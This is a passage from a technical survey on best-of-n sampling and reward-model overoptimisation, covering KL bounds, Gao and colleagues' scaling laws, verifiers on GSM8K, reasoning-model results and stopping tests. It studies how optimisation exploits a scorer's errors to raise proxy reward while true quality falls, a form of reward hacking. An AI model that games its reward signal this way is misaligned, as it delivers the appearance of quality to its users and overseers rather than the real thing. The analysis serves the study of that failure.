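A KL limit also fails to protect against a scorer with very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. Moving a tiny amount of probability to outputs with enormous errors adds little KL divergence but greatly raises the average score. When errors have light tails, loosening the penalty keeps improving the optimal policy's true quality. The reward models they tested appeared to have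 light tails, but they warn that future ones may not.

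## Overoptimisation of reward models as n increases

If a reward model's errors followed the Gaussian model of score and quality, every extra candidate would improve the selected output. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) were among the first to measure how far real reward models depart from this, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained reward models on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts, and used them to select among up to 2,048 summaries of the same post.

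### Training on pairs

Labellers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. If $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ the preferred summary and $y_l$ the other, training minimises

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the value of $\sigma$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. When the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. When it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. When it scores five points higher, the loss is below 0.01, so the pair hardly affects training.

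This loss constrains the scores only on the kinds of summary that labellers compared. A summary unlike any of them can get almost any score, and a search through thousands of candidates is likely to find some that score too high. The labels are also imperfect. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with a small edit that also shortened it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 62.6% of cases, while other people preferred it in 76.4%.

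Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the summaries that best-of-n selected using reward models and using ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster. Best-of-2,048 has a KL divergence of at most 6.6 nats from the base model. Reinforcement learning against an earlier version of the reward model moved the model much further from its base model, and labellers found that quality rose and then fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. One model in that series was 250 nats away, a distance that best-of-n would need about $e^{251}$ candidates to reach.

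### Estimating the result for every n

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. If the reward model that picked the answers had also judged them, the win rate would have been n/(n+1), or 98.5% for n = 64. A win rate of 68% corresponds to a lead of only 0.75 reward points.

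Asking people about every value of n would have taken too many comparisons, so Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the answers the original model selected. They estimated the result for every n from one pool of answers, using the estimator applied earlier to the steel-ship answers. They ranked the answers by the original model's scores and measured their quality by the second model's. The estimator weights each answer by counting the subsets of size n in which it ranks highest. The answer with rank $i$ is the best of such a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. A single pool of 64 answers per question covers every n from 1 to 64, whereas running best-of-n once for each n would take 2,080.

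The estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected them to be too optimistic for larger n, since selection would eventually find answers that both reward models score too highly. They also compared increasing n with using a larger model at the same total computation. Moderate selection was generally worthwhile, and the efficient combinations included best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion.

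### A gold model with up to 60,000 candidates

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements to find where quality peaks than people could provide, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The base model had 1.2 billion parameters. They expressed gold rewards in standard deviations.

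They found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. They settled on this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran n = 60,000, so its success there was a genuine prediction. Many formulas can be made to fit a curve that has already been drawn, and this one also worked on data nobody had collected yet.

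The derivative of $R$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The value $\alpha/2\beta$ is the location of the maximum, although one of their captions gives it as the maximum score. Since the KL divergence is about $\log n - 1$ for large n, the best number of candidates is roughly $e^{1 + \mathrm{KL}^*}$.

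For a proxy with $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.15 (invented values), the peak is at $d$ = 2, where $d^2$ = 4 nats, which corresponds to 147 candidates.

| Candidates | 4 | 6 | 16 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Sixteen candidates give 90% of the best possible gain with about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the peak, and 60,000 candidates still give a larger gain than four. The gain returns to zero only at $d$ = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates. With a proxy like this one, a developer who sets n too high mostly wastes computation.

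However, the best n is very sensitive to the proxy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.2 moves the peak from 147 candidates to 25, and lowering it to 0.1 moves the peak to about 22,000. Measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold rewards, so a developer with a new reward model can't use the formula to decide where to stop.

The proxy's scores don't show where the peak is either, because they keep rising past it. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, using each to select among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The model trained with the standard pairwise loss gave its selections the highest scores of the three, but the gold model scored those selections lowest.

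### Two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues relate the two terms of the formula to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The $\alpha$ term reflects ordinary noise, as in the Gaussian model with correlation $\rho$ between score and quality. The gain in that model is roughly $\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42.

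Since such noise can't make the curve turn down, they attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation, since a larger model should generalise better to unusual outputs. The explanation is still an interpretation of a fitted curve, because they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

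With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Guessing gives a pairwise loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686 and four passes over them lowered it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

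Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for base models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. The comparison covers only two base models, but it suggests that the proxy, rather than the generator, determines how many candidates are too many.

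### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The predicted gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. The formula can't be right for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at zero. Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n to overoptimise, and also to achieve the same improvement. In the experiments of Nakano and colleagues, the largest model was about 12 nats from its base model after reinforcement learning, and people preferred its answers 58% of the time. Best-of-64 reached 68% with at most 3.2 nats.

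The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, with each step starting from the changed model. Some of these changes add to the KL divergence but are unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but then peaked at a higher gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated the two methods' summaries about equally when the average proxy reward was the same.

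Nakano and colleagues give other possible reasons for best-of-64's lead. It uses far more computation per question and can visit many more websites. Their reward model was also trained mainly on outputs from imitation-trained models and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on outputs from reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little benefit over best-of-n alone.

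In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Best-of-n uses only the order of a reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

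Removing the separate reward model does not prevent the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation and two related methods. As divergence from the base model grew, the win rate against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Many of the models that could move far from the base model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. The choice between the two formulas therefore shouldn't be treated as strong theoretical evidence.

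### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise with more training comparisons but found no equally clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change. In the law of Aouad and colleagues, the gain itself grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats.

The limit from $K$ is the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound derived earlier. The limit from $M$ has a similar proof. Picking a response that appears in no comparison gains nothing on average. Let $Z$ be the lead over the average, in gold reward, of the best suitable response that does appear in one, or zero if there is none above average. No method can gain more than the average of $Z$. With $p$ again the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt, and for any positive $t$, replacing the largest term by the sum of all of them gives

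$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as in the earlier proof, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of the KL divergence, so the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

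They also show that a gain of this order is achievable. With 300,000 comparisons, one can look at 600,000 responses once each, or compare every pair among 775 responses and so rank them completely. The logarithm of 775 is half that of 600,000, so ranking 775 responses comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit when both $K$ and the number of suitable responses are large. This strategy still works when the labels are noisy, because each response takes part in hundreds of comparisons and the errors average out.

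This law does not predict a fall in quality. The scorer in their proof gives every response its expected quality given the comparisons, so an unfamiliar response gets an average score and selection does not favour it. Real reward models, however, sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores. The law therefore describes the height of the peak but not the decline beyond it, which has to be measured.

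### The test with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and they increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from two (600 comparisons) to 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold reward.

They fitted several curves to the peak gains of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives R² for three of these curves. "Noisy" labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them contradict the gold scores. The last row uses the tilted policy instead of best-of-n.

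| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B, exact, tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The data rule out growth as fast as $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit almost equally well, and which one fits slightly better depends on whether the labels are exact or noisy. This is expected because the two curves, rescaled to share the same endpoints, differ by at most about 4% of their range between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better than $\log M$.

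The fit is also better than the theory's assumptions justify, since the gold scores were not Gaussian for any of the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined in detail. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. Every increase in $M$ also added new prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Adding more comparisons for the same few prompts might help much less.

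### What the law implies for n

For best-of-n, the KL budget of about $\log(pM)$ that Aouad and colleagues recommend means that $\log n - 1$ should be about $\log(pM)$, so that

$$n \approx e\,pM$$

The number of candidates should therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Suppose one compared response in 1,000 suits a typical prompt and the scorer learned from 100,000 comparisons. The rule then gives a budget of 4.6 nats and 272 candidates. With 200,000 comparisons, it gives 5.3 nats and 544 candidates. Doubling both the data and the computation raises the theoretical limit on the gain by only 7%.

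Nobody can measure $p$ for a real reward model, which can learn from a comparison even when neither response suits the new prompt. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting n than for choosing its initial value. A developer who has found a good n for one reward model can try doubling n after doubling the number of comparisons. The method of Nakano and colleagues is more practical for finding the initial value. It requires one pool of outputs and a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. The developer can raise n until the second model's score levels off. Because the second model will share some of the first one's errors, the resulting n is more likely to be too high than too low.

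Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to choose the best n for each proxy, so their gains are what a developer could achieve by knowing exactly when to stop increasing n.

### A model in place of human judgement

Nearly all studies of overoptimisation have used a gold model instead of people, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both use one. A gold model makes n = 60,000 practical, but the experiment then measures that model's scores rather than human judgements.

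Gao and colleagues asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected answers with a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. This is ordinary overoptimisation. But best-of-30,000 returned a remark about potholes damaging passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored a wrong answer above the correct one.

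If the proxy and the gold model share an error, outputs that benefit from it count as improvements, as with related translation metrics. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models' errors may be correlated. Their gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama model as gold and Qwen models as proxies, which should reduce the number of shared errors. Their noisy labels are also closer to human data, but the noise was random, and people's mistakes often aren't. For example, a preference for confident or longer answers would not average out over more comparisons.

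In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on short stories. It agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen, but they point out that this is little evidence of its reliability on stories by a model trained to score well. They also used smaller reward models to train models to write stories, and found that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to how highly the resulting writer would be rated. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate type of reward model produced the writer with the higher peak rating. Repeating part of the evaluation with a different learned judge gave an inconclusive result.

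Human judges have confirmed the rise and fall in summaries that Stiennon and colleagues produced with reinforcement learning. The human evidence on best-of-n is more limited. It covers up to 2,048 candidates for summaries and 64 for answers to questions, and the clearest decline came from selecting by ROUGE. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. Until someone runs one, the gold-model curves are better evidence for the shape of the relationship than for the n at which people would start to notice worse answers, which could well be smaller than the n at which the curves turn down.

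## Best-of-n on problems with checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, there is no doubt about the gold reward. An experimenter can check thousands of outputs against an answer key without asking people or training a gold model. Programming problems with thorough tests are nearly as convenient. The scorer still has to select an output without the key, so the experimenter can count how often it picks a wrong answer when a right one was available.

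### Coverage and selected accuracy

Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try. All n tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Coverage is also the accuracy of the oracle selector. If each candidate has a probability $p$ = 0.2 of being correct, coverage is 59% with four candidates and 97% with 16, and about three more candidates halve the chance that none is correct. Even a problem with $p$ = 0.001 reaches 95% coverage at about 3,000 candidates.

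A real system has to return one answer. Suppose its scorer passes every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the answers that pass. With $p$ = 0.2, 20% of tries are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong but still pass. An answer that passes is therefore correct with probability 0.20/0.28, or 71%. At least one of n answers passes with probability $1-0.72^n$, so the selected accuracy is $0.71 \times (1-0.72^n)$.

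| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| Selected accuracy | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% |

The gap is much wider on hard problems. If $p$ is 0.01, coverage is almost 100% at 1,000 candidates, but the same check passes about ten wrong answers for every correct one, and selected accuracy levels off at 9%. A stricter check would help far more than additional candidates.

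Accuracy in this example levels off but never falls, because the check scores all passing answers equally. With a scorer that gives graded scores, accuracy can fall.

### The verifier experiment on GSM8K

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to write worked solutions and trained a second model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution is correct.

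To train the verifier, they drew 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and labelled each one by its final answer alone. These labels need no human marking, but they count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. The verifier makes a prediction $v_t$ after every token of a solution, and training minimises the average of

$$(v_t - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier that made only one prediction, at the end of the solution, learned faster at first but soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting at every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the right answers.

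They stopped fine-tuning the base model after two passes through the data to protect coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. With more passes, the accuracy of a single attempt kept improving, but coverage dropped sharply as the solutions became less varied.

When a verifier chose the best of 100 solutions from a model with 6 billion parameters, the result was slightly better than single answers from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The verifier helped only when the training set was large enough. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. As with the tiny channel models in translation, a scorer could be useful even when it was far weaker than the generator.

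Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter models improved as the number of solutions sampled per problem rose to 400, then fell. Cobbe et al. (2021) attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which sampling more solutions is more likely to find. Gold reward declines in a similar way on preference tasks, but the fall in accuracy is clearer evidence that selection is exploiting the scorer's errors, because an answer key cannot share those errors.

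They also let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, it worked best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, the top 30 or so. Voting limits the effect of a wrong solution with an unusually high score, since each solution gets only one vote.

### Reasoning models in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 the best models did so well on GSM8K that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) instead reports results on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams with one sample per problem. *Majority voting* over 64 samples, which returns the most common final answer, raised this to 83%. Reranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15.

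The scoring function chose from about 16 times as many samples as the vote did, and OpenAI gave no figure for voting with 1,000 samples or for reranking 64. The ten-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much better a learned scorer is than voting. The reranking result still shows that a scorer could reach high accuracy with 1,000 samples, well beyond the 400 at which Cobbe and colleagues' results peaked.

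Voting helped much less on GPQA-Diamond, the science questions where Hu found that no selector could gain much. It raised o1's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.0%, but lowered it on the biology questions from 69.2% to 68.4%.

OpenAI's programming results come closer to separating coverage from selection. A version of o1 with further training in programming competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many programs and chose 50 using the published tests, tests written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, above the gold medal threshold. This score is close to a measure of coverage, because extra wrong submissions don't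 lower it. If the 50 programs were chosen from a pool of about 10,000, selection achieved just over a quarter of the possible improvement over random submission.

Anthropic gave a similar account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, distinguishing serial computation, in which the model reasons for longer in one attempt, from parallel computation, in which it makes several attempts. According to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, the company's researchers sampled independent lines of reasoning and chose one without knowing the true answer. They could choose by majority vote, by asking a second copy of the model to check the work, or by using a learned scoring function.

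For its published AIME and GPQA results, Anthropic generated 256 responses per problem and used a learned scorer. R&D World reports AIME scores of 61.3% for a single attempt and 80.0% with parallel attempts, and a GPQA score of 84.8% with parallel attempts. As with o1, these figures don't include coverage, so we can't compare the 19-point gain on AIME with the gain from a perfect selector.

### The Energy Outcome Reward Model

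Neither company described its scorer in detail. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that anyone can reproduce, the Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM). A Transformer encoder processes the problem and one complete solution, preceded by an extra token whose final state summarises the whole text. A small network converts that state into a single energy, and the system returns the candidate solution with the lowest energy.

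Like Cobbe and colleagues, they label solutions only by their final answers. For one problem with a set $C$ of correct solutions and a set $W$ of wrong ones, the loss is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{w \in W}\log\big(1+e^{E(c)-E(w)}\big)$$

With $r = -E$, this is the usual pairwise loss for reward models. The main differences from an ordinary preference model are that an answer key supplies the labels and that training uses every correct–wrong pair for a problem. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong provide no pairs, so training skips them.

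Jiang and colleagues drew 256 solutions from each of five base models for every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They also used 256 candidates per problem at test time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Base model | GSM8K, base model alone | GSM8K with EORM | MATH, base model alone | MATH with EORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 75.6 | 2.5 | 21.8 |
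| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 91.0 | 12.9 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 90.7 | 28.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

Most of these gains are very large, but better training sometimes did as well without selection. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B solved 55.4% of MATH, and a DeepSeekMath model trained with reinforcement learning solved 88.2% of GSM8K. Both beat EORM's results for the same base model, although Jiang and colleagues describe EORM as the best across models.

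They present EORM as an alternative to majority voting, which they consider wasteful because it needs many samples. But their main results don't include a majority vote over the same 256 solutions, so we can't tell from them how much the learned energy adds. The closest comparison in those results is with TTRL, which retrains the base model on the test problems using majority-vote answers as labels. On four unfamiliar test sets, with 64 samples per problem, EORM averaged 49.9% with Llama 3, and TTRL averaged 46.5%. With Qwen 2.5, EORM averaged 74.3% and TTRL 73.5%.

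*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) provides another rough comparison. It analyses GSM8K solutions by an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B that solved 77% of problems per try, the same as in the table. Voting levelled off at 87%, so EORM's 90.7% would be an advantage of about four points over voting. The prompts and the problems tested may differ, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

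### Competition between the highest scores

Best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this fact to work out when more candidates help. If each candidate is correct with probability $p$, n candidates include about $np$ correct answers and $n(1-p)$ wrong ones. When n is large, the result depends much more on the upper tails of the two groups' scores than on their averages.

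This example uses the earlier problem with $p$ = 0.2 but replaces the pass-or-fail check with a graded scorer. Its scores are Gaussian, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. A random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 91% of the time, so this scorer would do well on a standard test of reward models. The next table gives the accuracy of best-of-n with this scorer, calculated by numerical integration.

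| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected accuracy | 20% | 48% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 23% | 3% |

Accuracy peaks at about 18 candidates, when coverage is already 98%, and then falls towards zero because the winning score rises with n and higher-scoring answers in this range are less likely to be correct. Of the answers that score 4, 69% are correct, compared with 33% at a score of 6 and less than 1% at 8. The share is so low at 8 because that score is five standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only four above the mean for wrong ones.

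The maximum of $m$ Gaussian scores grows roughly as $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the higher maximum, whatever the means are. Yano and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which for Gaussian scores are as follows.

| Scores | Accuracy as n grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Correct answers vary more, or both vary equally and correct answers have the higher mean | Approaches 100% |
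| Wrong answers vary more, or both vary equally and wrong answers have the higher mean | Approaches 0% |
| Both groups have the same distribution | Stays at $p$ |

These limits don't determine accuracy at small n. Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy whenever the scorer ranks the correct answer higher in more than half of the correct–wrong pairs. A scorer can therefore help at small n and hurt at large n, as in the example, or do the reverse.

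Even in the favourable regime, selected accuracy improves much more slowly than coverage. If the standard deviation of scores is 1.2 times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones, the error rate falls roughly as $n^{-0.44}$, ignoring factors that change more slowly. Halving the error rate then takes nearly five times as many candidates. With equal standard deviations, the error rate falls more slowly than any fixed power of $n$.

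### A warning test based on scores alone

Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up:

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. In the example, $n^* = e^{4.5}$, or 90. Accuracy there is 53%, ten points below the peak, so $n^*$ is not the best n. Yano and colleagues say as much and call it an approximate crossover. The formula ignores how many answers of each kind there are. Replacing $\log n$ with $\log np$ for correct answers and $\log n(1-p)$ for wrong ones moves the crossover to about 17, very close to the true peak. They considered this correction but left it out because it hardly changed accuracy in their experiments.

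A deployed system doesn't know which answers are correct, so the test estimates the two groups from the scores of the candidates already drawn. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians and assumes that the group with the higher mean contains the correct answers. The system stops drawing when it has at least 32 candidates, the group with the lower mean has the larger standard deviation, and the estimated $n^*$ is no greater than the number already drawn. It then returns the candidate with the highest score.

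The assumption about the groups failed in 11% of cases in their data, where wrong answers had the higher mean. Stopping early is harmful mainly when correct answers also have the larger standard deviation, because accuracy would then recover at large n. Both conditions held in only 1.4% of cases. A mixture fitted to unlabelled scores could also separate answers by something other than correctness, such as length or format.

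### Tests with real reward models

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score solutions that Brown and colleagues had released in 2024, with 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and base model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score but wrong answers had the larger variance. In the Gaussian model, this combination makes selection fail when n is large enough.

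That figure probably overstates the danger, for two reasons. The first is that $n^*$ may be far larger than any practical number of candidates. With their summary statistics, the formula gives an $n^*$ of about 22 for the reward model RAMO on GSM8K solutions by Llama 3 8B, but about 25,000 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on MATH solutions by the same base model.

The other reason is that variance counts very low scores as well as very high ones. On both sets of Llama 3 solutions, most of the reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. A long lower tail raises the variance without making a wrong answer more likely to be selected. Gaussian curves also fitted the scores poorly. For the smallest Skywork model, the Gaussian fit passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. The general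 argument about upper tails doesn't depend on Gaussian scores, but the formula for $n^*$ and the stopping test do.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. "Declining cases" are those where Yano and colleagues found that a larger budget eventually harmed selection.

| | 32 candidates | 256 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, drawing the full number | 33.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
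| All cases, with the stopping test | 33.5 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Declining cases, drawing the full number | 15.7 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| Declining cases, with the stopping test | 15.7 | 16.2 | 8.6 |

Overall accuracy kept rising to 8,192 candidates because improvements on other problems outweighed the decline. A rising average can therefore hide worsening selection on many problems. The stopping test reduced computation by 28% with almost no loss in overall accuracy, but it prevented only about a third of the loss on the declining cases. With another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, it reduced computation by 32% and raised overall accuracy at 8,192 candidates from 34.3% to 35.0%. The evidence for the test is stronger as a way to save computation than as protection against a bad scorer.

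### Correlated samples and the effective number

Bay and Yearick use survey statistics to assess the value of extra samples. A pollster learns less from interviewing ten people from one household than ten people from different households, because members of a household tend to agree. Similarly, many attempts at one problem provide little information about a model's accuracy on a whole set of problems.

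Let each attempt succeed with probability $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the success of two attempts at the same problem. The variance of the number of successes includes $s(1-s)$ for each attempt and $\rho s(1-s)$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, for a total of

$$n\,s(1-s)\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

The success rate is therefore as precise as one from the following number of independent attempts:

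$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This *effective number of samples* cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Bay and Yearick measured correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 on GSM8K and MATH, using solutions released by Brown and colleagues. At these correlations, 10,000 attempts at one problem estimate average accuracy about as well as single attempts at two different problems. Testing more problems therefore improves the estimate more than sampling the same ones again.

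The correlation arises almost entirely because some problems are harder than others. Bay and Yearick also compared five runs of a small Llama model on the same problems and found a correlation of only 0.0007 within a problem. By the same formula, 256 attempts at one problem are equivalent to 217 independent ones. At least for this model and sampling temperature, repeated attempts at a problem are therefore close to independent, as the coverage formula and the tail analysis assume.

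Coverage across a set of problems depends on how much they differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.4 per try and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 0.2. With 16 candidates, the coverage formula predicts 97% from that average, but the true figure is 50%. When difficulty varies smoothly and includes many very hard problems, the gap between coverage and its limit shrinks as a power of n instead of exponentially.

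### Do the two analyses agree?

The effective number of samples limits how precisely one can measure accuracy, but Bay and Yearick point out that it does not limit selection. They derive a separate ceiling for majority voting. As n grows, the vote settles on the base model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct. With 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, the small Llama model's coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Voting still reached 45% because wrong answers were often scattered, so a correct answer could win without a majority.

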